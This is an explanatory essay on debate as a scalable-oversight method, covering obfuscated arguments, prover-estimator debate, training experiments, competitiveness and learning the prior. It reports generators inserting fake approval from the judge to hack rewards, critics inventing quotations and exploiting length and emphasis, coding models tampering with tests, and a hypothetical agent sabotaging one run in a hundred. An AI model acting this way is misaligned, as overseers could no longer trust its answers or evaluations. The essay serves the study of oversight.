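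The other hope is a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even when the full proof is long and fragile. A protocol that used this kind of knowledge could accept long chains that prover-estimator debate rejects. The lower bound of Li and colleagues doesn't rule out such a protocol, because their checker learns about the leaves only by requesting judgments. They ask, similarly, whether a protocol could use the second debater's ability to solve the same problems as the first. Barnes noted that even a protocol that recognised when debaters would know of a flaw would miss knowledge that can't be backed by an argument people can follow.

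Irving agreed with her comment. He thought later experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem, and hoped for more debates with human participants and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscation. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply, and to aim for very reliable correct answers instead of a statistically significant improvement over a baseline.

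Another reader, Thomas Kwa, asked for an example of a claim without a stable argument. Barnes answered that stability trades off against length, and that what matters is how quickly a debate produces evidence about which side is dishonest. Irving added that the prover must also be able to answer its own subclaims. Otherwise one could rewrite any problem in an algebraic form that provides plenty of independent evidence, but only about questions neither debater can answer.

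Pfau expects models to generalise usefully from checkable tasks to looser ones even without debate training, and he thought the practical value of debate depends on how many resources it takes to make that generalisation more reliable. To assess how often debaters can find stable arguments, he suggested questions such as whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different, correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence of a proof's naturalness would look like.

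On the evidence so far, prover-estimator debate improves safety by removing the reward for defending a wrong answer with an obfuscated argument. But a correct answer that only a long chain of argument can support still gets almost no reward unless developers run about as many debates as naive search would take, so what debate can supervise remains limited.

Prover-estimator debate doesn't quite refuse such answers. The prover can say only "yes" or "no", so on a question without a stable argument both replies may earn almost no reward, and training may not determine which one the model gives. If the estimator is well trained, developers can infer from a low average reward that something is wrong across the training questions, but not which answers to distrust.

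## What do training experiments with language models show?

Experiments with language models can show what happens when training rewards a model for winning, which the physics debates couldn't do because people filled every role. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) notes that by 2024, persuasive debaters had helped weaker judges who couldn't read the source text, and self-play training, in which a model debates copies of itself, had made judges more accurate.

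An experiment provides evidence about obfuscation only if it includes answers that the opponent recognises as wrong but whose flaw the opponent can't find. Otherwise, a poor result may just mean that the judge was easy to fool or the opponent made weak objections.

### Competition mathematics with a model as judge

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward. They compared three training signals:

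- **Model judge alone.** The generator writes a solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decides whether the final answer is right.
- **Debate.** A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes one short critique before the judge decides.
- **True answers.** A program compares the final answer with the known one.

The judge gives eight verdicts on each solution. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts that favour the solution, and the critic's reward is the rest. The judge stays fixed during training, and on its own it solves only 66.7% of the held-out problems.

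| Training signal | Best accuracy on held-out problems | Distance from true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 72.6% | 4.7 points |
| Debate | 74.7% | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 77.3% | |

Debate therefore recovered 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. That percentage is uncertain because there was only one run with true answers, compared with three with the judge alone and four with debate. Debate would have recovered about 65% of the gap if the real figure for true answers were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and about 35% if the real figure were equally far above the estimate.

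How accuracy changes during training matters more than how high it peaks. With the judge alone, the generator's accuracy rose and then fell while its reward kept rising, which is reward hacking. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much of the training run. Developers need true answers to know when accuracy has peaked, and debate is meant for tasks where they have none. They would probably train past the peak, so comparing only peak accuracy understates the practical benefit of debate.

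Kenton and colleagues track hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts are always right and 0 when they are no better than chance. Suppose the generator solves 70 of 100 problems. At first the judge accepts 65 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so the average reward is 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.63. Later the judge accepts 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones, so the reward rises to 0.96 and the coefficient falls to 0.20, although the generator still solves only 70 problems. In the actual experiments, the coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

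Without a critic, the generator learned to include approving comments in its solutions, written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

These tricks also transfer easily between problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the generator hacked the judge sooner. They concluded that learning to persuade a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the judge has the same weaknesses on every question.

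### The critic hacks the judge too

The critic has an advantage because it writes its attack after seeing the solution. In early runs with no length limit, critiques grew much longer and won on almost all problems because the judge preferred long text. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques above 50, 100 or 150 words, and training became stable at all three limits. They think players will probably learn to hack the judge during debate training unless developers restrict them.

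Even with the limits, the critic didn't learn to be honest. Its standard prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did later, because it was rewarded only for defeating the generator. In a summary also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe the critic using bold type, capitals and claims of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. They accept some lying by the critic, since developers would keep only the generator's first answer after training. But they worry that a length limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

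Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, which made these problems worse. The critic made up quotations and accused the generator of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply to the critique raised accuracy close to what the stronger judge had achieved with a single critique. The reply had made no difference with the stronger judge.

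Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a smaller experiment from July 2026 that used an easier set of mathematics problems. Its debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, limited to 768 tokens for each turn or stretch of reasoning. With a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, debate produced more accurate solutions than training on the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the methods' accuracy was hard to distinguish.

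In the version with two critic turns, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to call the solution correct in its first turn and attack it strongly in its last, when the generator could no longer reply. Accuracy still rose because a correct solution was still the generator's best chance of winning. The published curves come from a single random seed, and the team had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

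### Did the critic face flaws it could not find?

DeepMind's published transcripts suggest ordinary mistakes. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many orders are possible for the typing after lunch. A generator trained on the judge alone answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain.

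That answer assumes that letter 9 arrives after lunch and is typed first. But the secretary may already have typed it, or may type it after some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 places or be missing, which gives k + 2 orders, and the total over all cases is 704. A careful reader can find this single faulty assumption, but the judge missed it. The solution also contained invented approval from the critic.

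In a transcript from debate training, the generator minimised an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its lower bound. The critic pointed out that no allowed values reach it, and the judge ruled against the solution. Debate worked as intended here, and the critic could locate and explain the error in under 100 words.

Kenton and colleagues also told the generator to solve each problem in private, then hide a single subtle error, such as a wrong sign, in a convincing solution. At first it made crude leaps and sometimes revealed its instructions. With more training, it ignored the instructions and solved the problems correctly, and accuracy peaked at about its usual level. This is encouraging about deception that comes from a prompt, but it is weak evidence about obfuscated arguments. The generator never became good at hiding errors, so the critic never faced skilled attempts,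 and a critic can find a sign error by checking each line.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They kept the generator fixed and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the true verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy or may rarely change.

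Obfuscation would also produce a critic that recognises wrong solutions but can't convince the judge, so the critic's skill at classification doesn't rule obfuscation out. But there are simpler explanations here. The solutions are short, the critic can rework each problem in hidden reasoning of any length, and half of its task was to persuade the judge that correct solutions are correct. The judge also has to decide whether the final answer is right, and showing that a step is wrong doesn't settle this, because a solution with a bad step may still end in the right number. The judge may then have to solve the problem itself.

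The debates also ended after one critique, or one critique and a reply. Neither debater split a claim into subclaims, so there was no tree of subclaims in which an obfuscated argument's flaw could get lost. The remaining 2.6 points are best read as a measure of how good the judge and critic were, and they provide very little evidence about obfuscation.

Kenton and colleagues asked a generator without a critic to write its solution in short, numbered steps, which should be easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format left the model less capacity for the mathematics. This result bears on proposed remedies such as doubly-efficient debate, which requires far more writing but also adds an opponent who points to the wrong step.

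### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so in July 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a group working on scalable oversight, imitated them without updating any model. It used best-of-N, which samples many outputs and keeps the one with the best score. For each solution, the method finds the critiques that lower the judge's score most, then picks the solution with the highest score after those critiques. For example, if one program's score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 after a strong critique and another's falls from 0.7 to 0.6, the method picks the second program, though the judge alone would have picked the first.

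The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B. For each question, the team sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500. The 28 questions covered programming contests, colour-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in Lean.

Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on the programming questions as selection became stronger, but raised it by about 20 points on the puzzles. Adding a critic reduced reward hacking on the programming and Lean questions. Letting the generator reply to the critic raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean, where giving the generator more thinking time worked better than debate.

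Surprisingly, strengthening the critic by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, instead of using an ordinary one, made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, extra critiques helped mainly when the team averaged the judge's scores over them. The team considers the question unsettled because the samples were small and harder questions might give a different result.

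This null result seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments, where a critic that didn't learn alongside the generator did no better than having no critic. This may be because best-of-N only chooses among outputs the model already produces and treats each question separately, while a generator in real training can discover a trick that works on a fixed critic on every question. The DeepMind evidence is preliminary too, so whether both sides must learn is still open.

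For obfuscation, results on individual questions matter more than the average. A stronger critic would make no difference if one attempt were enough to find the flaw, or if no number of attempts would find it. Selecting the best critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, because those critiques contained a specific input on which the program failed.

One of these programs used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. The correct average is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and then four on average to reach the other. The strong critique gave the correct answer as 4, and the judge then gave the program no chance of being right. This input does refute the formula, so the judge's verdict was correct, but it relied on a wrong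 calculation that the judge evidently hadn't checked.

The closest example to a flaw that cannot be found comes from a program that chooses the cheapest mix of two types of machine. Its search method works only if the cost falls to a single lowest point and then rises. The critic correctly identified that rounding can break this assumption, but even the strongest critique gave no input on which the program fails. The examples in that critique contained arithmetic mistakes, and the program handled them correctly. Selecting stronger critiques made accuracy worse on this question.

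Yet a failing input is easy to construct. Suppose the mix must handle 8 units, one type of machine handles 5 units for a price of 3, and the other handles 3 units for a price of 1. Three machines of the second type are enough, at a cost of 3. The program compares using one such machine (total cost 4) with using two (total cost 5). Because one is cheaper, it never tries three and returns 4. A short script that tried small numbers would quickly find this failure.

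The critic struggled because it lacked tools and thinking time. The team had switched off hidden reasoning to save money, so critics often proposed several flaws and withdrew them in front of the judge before reaching a real one, which made the judge distrust them. Still, the exchange resembles the one Barnes and Christiano feared. The critic says that the program must fail somewhere but can't show where, and its instructions forbid it to concede, so it would attack a correct program in much the same way.

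### Judges who follow the critic

Two further studies tested judges without training the debaters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the critic decide whether to agree with a solution. They compared this with consultancy, in which a single model defends its own answer. The next table shows debate's gains in balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

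| Subject | Debaters and judge | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 13.1 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 6.3 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 5.8 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 2.3 (could be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 14.3 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.1 (could be chance) |
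| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.7 (could be chance) |

Debate helped judges mainly by leading them to reject wrong solutions. It worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge could check an objection. Weaker judges tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Further rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing.

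Much of the gain seems to come from judges believing the critic. For the Qwen3.5-122B and 35B pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The gap may partly reflect harder questions, since critics are more likely to be wrong on those. A commenter on the study objected that a critic who is allowed to agree only assists the judge, and that scalable oversight needs a test with real opponents. Elasky and colleagues replied that they plan to train debaters in both settings.

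Their setup can't reveal obfuscation, because no one had trained the generator to win with wrong answers. When the critic was wrong, it had misjudged whether the solution was correct, not just failed to locate a flaw. A judge could seemingly avoid the problem by trusting a critic that says a solution is wrong without finding the flaw, but only if the critic isn't rewarded for every rejection. With that reward, the critic's verdicts stop being informative, as the DeepMind runs showed.

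Carro and colleagues tested debate with 507 people and with model judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims about little-known technologies, such as whether mirror life raises safety concerns. Each copy took three turns of at most 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy did not improve accuracy. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance.

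This is a real gain for people, but from a low starting point. The design gave about half the judges a false belief about the topic, and guessing between two claims would give 50% accuracy. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the data don't support that claim. The debates contained nothing like a hidden flaw, because the false claims contradicted known facts that the opposing debater could state.

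### Training the prover-estimator protocol

Unlike these experiments, Guan and Hou's direct test of prover-estimator debate split claims into subclaims. Both debaters started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and debated answers to multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger models judged the final subclaims by majority vote. Guan and Hou trained the estimator in each of up to 100 rounds and the prover in every fifth, in line with the protocol designers' advice.

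Guan and Hou say the models either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information, instead of reaching the equilibrium. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that the small scale alone doesn't explain it.

A test with one size of model can't establish that last point. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability, and the scoring then recorded zero error. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on subclaims, whereas in the theory it learns only from its rewards in the game. This should have made its task easier. It also gave a debater true labels during training, which developers wouldn't have on the questions debate is meant for. The failure therefore shows that this game is hard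 to train with weak models, but it doesn't contradict the soundness theorem.

The experiment doesn't isolate obfuscation either, since the estimator may have missed flaws simply because it reads poorly. Each subclaim was about a passage that the estimator had access to, and stronger models could determine whether it was true.

Some theorists support the wider complaint that a good equilibrium is of little use if training can't find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to research on scalable oversight. *Debate is efficient with your time* lists as an open problem which of its theoretical protocols will work with real language models.

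### How to measure obfuscation directly

A wrong verdict in these experiments can come from a judge who misreads the debate, a critic who doesn't understand the solution, or a flaw that no critic of that strength could find. A direct test of the last cause should keep the judge and critic the same and change only how hard the flaw is to find.

Researchers can plant a flaw in a simple program, such as one that doubles a number, by adding a line that passes the input through a cryptographic hash function. This scrambles the input in a way that is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. If the scrambled input equals a stored value, the program's answer is off by one.

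The experimenter makes two versions of the program. In the faulty version, the stored value comes from one secret input, and the program fails only on that input. In the sound version, the stored value is random, so almost certainly no allowed input produces it. The two look alike, and the only known way to tell them apart is to try inputs. The experimenter tells both debaters, but not the judge, which version they have, so that the debaters know the answer in the way a capable model might know it from experience.

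The debaters now recursively debate the claim that the program is right for every input, and at the end the judge runs it on a single input. The argument tree has exactly one false leaf when the program is the faulty version, as in the logical construction by Barnes and Christiano, and none when it is the sound version.

The number of inputs determines the difficulty. The next table shows the critic's chance of finding the failing input in a limited number of program runs.

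| Possible inputs | 1,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 98% | 100% |
| 32,768 | 3% | 100% |
| 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 1,073,741,824 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

In the first row, the critic can nearly always name the failing input, so wrong verdicts there reflect the quality of the judge and the debaters. If verdicts get worse further down the table, with the same models and almost the same program, the increase in errors measures the effect of obfuscation. The experimenter should record how often the judge accepts a faulty program and how often it rejects a sound one.

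Repeating the test at several strengths, with more runs, larger models or longer training, would show whether stronger debaters cope better. The theory predicts that a critic with a thousand times as many runs should cope with about a thousand times as many inputs before it fails. But if the dishonest debater may choose the number of inputs, it can easily undo that gain by adding a few binary digits. The theory also predicts that prover-estimator debate should stop rewarding the claim that a faulty program is right. It should give almost no reward to the same claim about a sound program either, because the claim depends on every input, which makes it as unstable as an argument can be.

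The hardness is assumed, because nobody has proved that functions of this kind exist. The programs are also artificial, so the test wouldn't show how often a trained model would produce obfuscated arguments on ordinary questions. But a protocol that fails the test can't handle such arguments when they occur.

To test whether a generator learns to obfuscate, developers could add a measurement to training runs like DeepMind's, which already have true answers and a critic with hidden reasoning. For each wrong solution, they would record whether the critic privately believed it was wrong and whether the flaw it named was real. In programming, they can easily check the flaw by running the program on the critic's example. They would then pass the solutions that the critic recognised as wrong but couldn't refute to a much stronger model, which could run code and search for longer. It would find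 some of these flaws quickly, like the one in the machine-buying program. If the share it couldn't find grew during training, the generator would be learning to obfuscate.

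## Can systems trained this way keep up with unconstrained ones?

In the DeepMind experiments, debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on a model judge and training on true answers. A developer choosing a training method has to decide how much of a shortfall is acceptable. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger split that decision into two questions:

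- **Training competitiveness:** Could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to use the method without losing that lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** If the method works, can the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do?

He asked both because building nothing is perfectly safe but leaves the world no better off. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but calls training competitiveness "implementation competitiveness."

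In May 2020, Hubinger was fairly hopeful that debate could compete in both training and performance. Training by self-play had worked for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. Debate's need for a human judge slows it down, but a model that predicts the judge's verdicts could do most of the judging. For performance, he relied on the theorem that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP, though he added that this might mean little in practice because no real model is arbitrarily strong. Seven months later, Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computation reach only MA, which removed most of that theoretical support. Hubinger thought amplification's performance depends on whether a tree of people can solve the hard problems. It would fall short if those problems need flashes of insight that the tree can't reproduce.

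### What debate adds to the bill

A single critique takes little computation. If the critic thinks for as long as the generator, the models produce about twice as much text per problem. If reinforcement learning takes up 20% of a developer's training computation, doubling it raises the total by 20%, which a team with a reasonable lead could probably manage.

Recursive debate can require far more computation. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the protocol of Li and colleagues guarantees only that one debate in 1,024 exposes a wrong answer. If training needed 1,024 debates for every attempt it would otherwise have made, the developer's total computation would rise about 206-fold, eliminating any lead.

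Training doesn't have to expose each falsehood separately, because a million debates about wrong answers would still expose about 980 of them. If the judge also errs at random in 1% of debates, there will be about 10,000 unrelated mistakes, but that number varies by only about 100 between sets of a million debates. The 980 would therefore be noticeable in the total, but hardly in a single training step. Whether debate needs a feasible amount of training depends partly on how much a model learns about honesty in general from each exposed lie.

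After training, these systems can run on no more compute than unconstrained ones. Kenton and colleagues keep only the generator's first answer and discard the critic, and amplification also trains the model to answer directly.

Debate adds overhead again if developers want it to keep checking the system while people use it. Buhl and colleagues propose this for an AI research agent. Every action the agent takes goes through debate, developers retrain the agent at regular intervals, and they use its final paper only if the paper passes each of n further debates. If a sound paper has a 95% chance of passing each debate, and the debates are independent, requiring it to pass ten would lead developers to reject about 40% of sound papers.

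### Four kinds of hard problem

Performance depends on which correct answers the method fails to reward.

| What a correct answer rests on | Example | Cost of supervising it by debate | Lead of an unconstrained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short solution that anyone can check | An exam timetable without clashes | None, because debate isn't needed | None |
| Much independent evidence | Whether a drug lowers blood pressure | Moderate | Cheaper training |
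| A long chain in which every step matters | Whether a bank can switch to new software in one weekend | Grows with the number of steps | Large for long chains |
| Judgment learned from data | Translating a language without example translations | There may be no argument to debate | Largest |

A timetable for 500 exams may be very hard to find, but a program can check it in a moment. Constrained and unconstrained systems can both train on the result of that check, so neither has an advantage.

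Suppose 30 of 40 trials of the drug found a benefit, and the claim is that most of them did. An opponent has to cast doubt on ten of those 30 trials at once to overturn the claim, so ρ is 3. If the claim about each trial needs four more equally stable splits, training takes on the order of 3^5 = 243 debates to expose a false answer. An unconstrained system might learn the answer with less training, but both can learn it as long as the trials don't share a flaw.

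The bank's plan might have 3,000 steps, any of which could stop the switch. The method needs about as many debates as there are steps, so it could handle 3,000 more easily than three million. Some steps, such as converting account records, might be provable in Lean. Others depend on what staff and suppliers will do. An unconstrained system that has seen thousands of such projects might recognise a good plan without going through the steps. A system trained by debate could have the same ability but get almost no reward for using it.

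In an example Barnes took from Christiano, a model could learn a language from a large amount of text and translate it well, yet be unable to show a judge who doesn't speak it why one translation is better. Buhl and colleagues raise the same concern about research taste, since a researcher may be right that an experiment is promising without being able to prove it.

The developer of an unconstrained system also needs a training signal, which may limit the system's lead even here, where it would seem largest. If outcomes eventually become known, as with weather forecasts, developers can train both systems on them. If they don't, the developer of the unconstrained system has to reward answers that look good to a person or another model. In the mathematics experiments, that kind of training made the generator better at convincing the judge of wrong answers and lowered its accuracy. An unconstrained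 system may therefore contain more knowledge than a debate-trained one without its answers reflecting it. Its lead is clearest where results can confirm its answers, as when a medicine works, and doubtful where nobody ever learns which system was right.

No one has measured how common each kind of problem is. Buhl and colleagues list as an open question whether many research questions will be hard to answer by step-by-step argument.

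### Would honesty spread to questions that debate can't check?

The limit may matter less than it seems, mainly because models may generalise. A model that has learned to be honest on thousands of questions that debate can verify might also be honest on the rest. Debate would then need to cover only enough questions to teach the model honesty, and the model could still use everything it had learned from data.

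Pfau holds a version of this view. Based on experience with current models, he expects models to generalise usefully from checkable tasks to looser ones, such as deciding which experiment to run next to test a debate protocol.

Kenton and colleagues provide some indirect support. They worry that a coding model rewarded for tampering with its tests will learn more generally that the ends justify the means. They see preventing such rewards as the main purpose of debate, ahead of training on special honesty datasets. If dishonest habits spread from one task to others, removing the reward for them on checkable tasks should help elsewhere too. But Kenton and colleagues measured only competition mathematics, so their results don't show how far the benefit extends.

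#### What the safety case needs

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues shows how much has to hold before a developer could rely on a system trained by debate. Its research agent does tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 working days in 2025. The argument has four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to the equilibrium of the debate game. This requires evidence that the models haven't avoided strategies that would earn high rewards.
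2. At that equilibrium, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases. This requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments can't defeat and human judgments without large systematic errors.
3. The share of errors stays low during use, because training continues.
4. The company can tolerate that many errors.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly with current techniques. They treat stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because they expect the protocol to return no answer on unstable questions. However, the published version still requires the prover to answer "yes" or "no".

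To illustrate the fourth claim, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, at most 1% of them are bad on average, and sabotaging a research project takes 50 bad actions. If errors are random, a run has about ten bad actions and almost never reaches 50. But an agent that wanted to do harm could behave well in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues therefore say that runs must be isolated from one another, and they list coordination between runs as something that would undermine the argument.

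This plan mostly avoids relying on generalisation, because the agent keeps training on the questions it faces. The plan excludes questions that involve value judgments, so it doesn't apply to everything an unconstrained system might do.

Generalisation becomes important when a single mistake could be disastrous. Here, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a proven limit on errors should make people substantially more confident that a system is aligned in general. They also find it plausible that people judge worst where mistakes matter least, so the remaining errors would be harmless. They are "far from confident" in these extensions, and they list as an open problem how far honesty in answering questions leads to safe actions.

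#### Why the habit might not spread

One model might always report its beliefs, while another might do so only when debate can check the answer and otherwise give whatever answer sounds right to people. Both give the same answers to every checkable question, so debate training does not favor the honest model.

If training also includes questions that debate can't check, it may favour a model that aims to please the judge over an honest one. Suppose these make up 10% of the questions, and the judge approves a plausible falsehood 80% of the time but a true, strange-sounding answer only 60% of the time. When the truth sounds strange, the model that aims to please earns 0.2 more on average. If the truth sounds strange on all the uncheckable questions, its advantage is 0.02 per question over the whole mix. A few such rewards would be easy to miss because nobody can tell which of the approved answers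 are false. Leaving those questions out of training removes the reward for falsehood, but training then doesn't correct false answers to them either.

Barnes warned in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) that a model trained on questions people can answer may learn to give human-like answers even when it could give better ones. This is a natural way to generalise, since the training answers came from people.

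Researchers can test part of the argument by holding some questions with known answers out of debate training. If honesty carried over to those questions, the case for generalisation would be stronger. But these tests can't cover questions nobody can answer, and the model might behave differently on those. This seems to me the most serious weakness in the argument, because developers would rely on generalisation where they have the least evidence for it.

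### Google DeepMind's assessment

Google DeepMind weighed the same choice in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. The plan calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight" and sets the demanding goal that people's feedback on an answer should be as good as if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for giving it and had unlimited time to reflect.

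The plan describes obfuscated arguments as a remaining problem for debate and an area of active research. It says debate can't achieve its goal if honest debaters can't efficiently counter bad-faith arguments. The plan appeared in April 2025, two months before prover-estimator debate, so it doesn't assess that protocol.

DeepMind treats knowledge that a model can't put into words as a separate difficulty. Its plan calls for oversight methods that account for such knowledge, but it offers no way for debate to do so.

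Even so, DeepMind concentrated on debate. One alternative is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which developers accept flawed human supervision and change the training setup so that a stronger model generalises well from it. DeepMind was more hopeful about improving supervision through debate than about understanding and controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it. It also planned a second line of defence to prevent severe harm even if training produces a misaligned model.

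The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* takes a stricter position, hoping that every answer people rely on will trace back to a situation in which a person fully understood why it was correct. This avoids trusting generalisation, but it gives up most judgment learned from data, which is where unconstrained systems have their largest lead.

### Learning the prior

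Learning the prior, also called imitative generalisation, is an attempt to recover some of that judgment. Christiano proposed it in 2020, and Barnes explained a simplified version the following year. The aim is to describe what can be learned from the data in a form that people can read and apply themselves, rather than to have a model justify each answer, as in debate.

Barnes's example is a set of labelled dog photos in which every husky happens to stand on snow. The developers want to label a second set, in which some huskies stand on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels at the bottom of a photo mean "husky". People who don't know the breeds would still find that rule odd. The method uses their sense of what is plausible:

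1. Search for a text z of instructions for labelling the photos, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. Score each text by how plausible people find it and how well its instructions predict the known labels.
3. Give the best text to people, who use it to label a sample of the second set.
4. Train a model to imitate those people on the rest of the second set.

The score in step 2 is

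log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

where P(z) is the probability people give to the instructions before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to label y for photo x if they follow the instructions. The sum runs over all the labelled photos. If the snow rule and the wolf rule predict the labels equally well, the sums are equal and P(z) decides. A wolf rule that people find 100 times as plausible scores higher by log 100, or about 4.6.

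People can't score every candidate text, so models learn to predict their judgments. Each model, including the one that labels the second set, works on the same kind of examples it was trained on. People decide how to generalize from snow to grass instead of leaving that to the network. The result should resemble the answers people would give if they had learned from all the data themselves.

The hard part is finding a form for z that can hold everything a network has learned, that a computer can search efficiently and that people can understand. A text of everything a vision model has learned would be extremely long, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words. Barnes suggested using amplification or debate to help people work with such a long text. That could bring obfuscation back, because a dispute over whether the text is plausible may depend on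 a flaw that neither debater can locate.

Alternatively, z could be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that a certain neuron detects dog ears. Someone who can't see the photos could then label them using the outputs of detectors for ears, tails and fluffy coats, without instructions for processing every pixel. But a note might wrongly call a snow detector a husky detector and fit the training photos just as well. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that the detector ignores ears and tails. Nobody knows whether such notes could make everything in a large network understandable.

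Barnes called the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later explanation, also stresses that Christiano's original description left many details open. One route to safety suggested in an exchange with Irving under that post requires a reliable way to find out what a model knows and a way to make it act only on the knowledge that people can read. DeepMind's 2025 plan still cites only the posts from 2020 and 2021 for the method. DeepMind expects progress on this and related approaches to come mostly from experiments, unless the theory of how models generalise advances dramatically.
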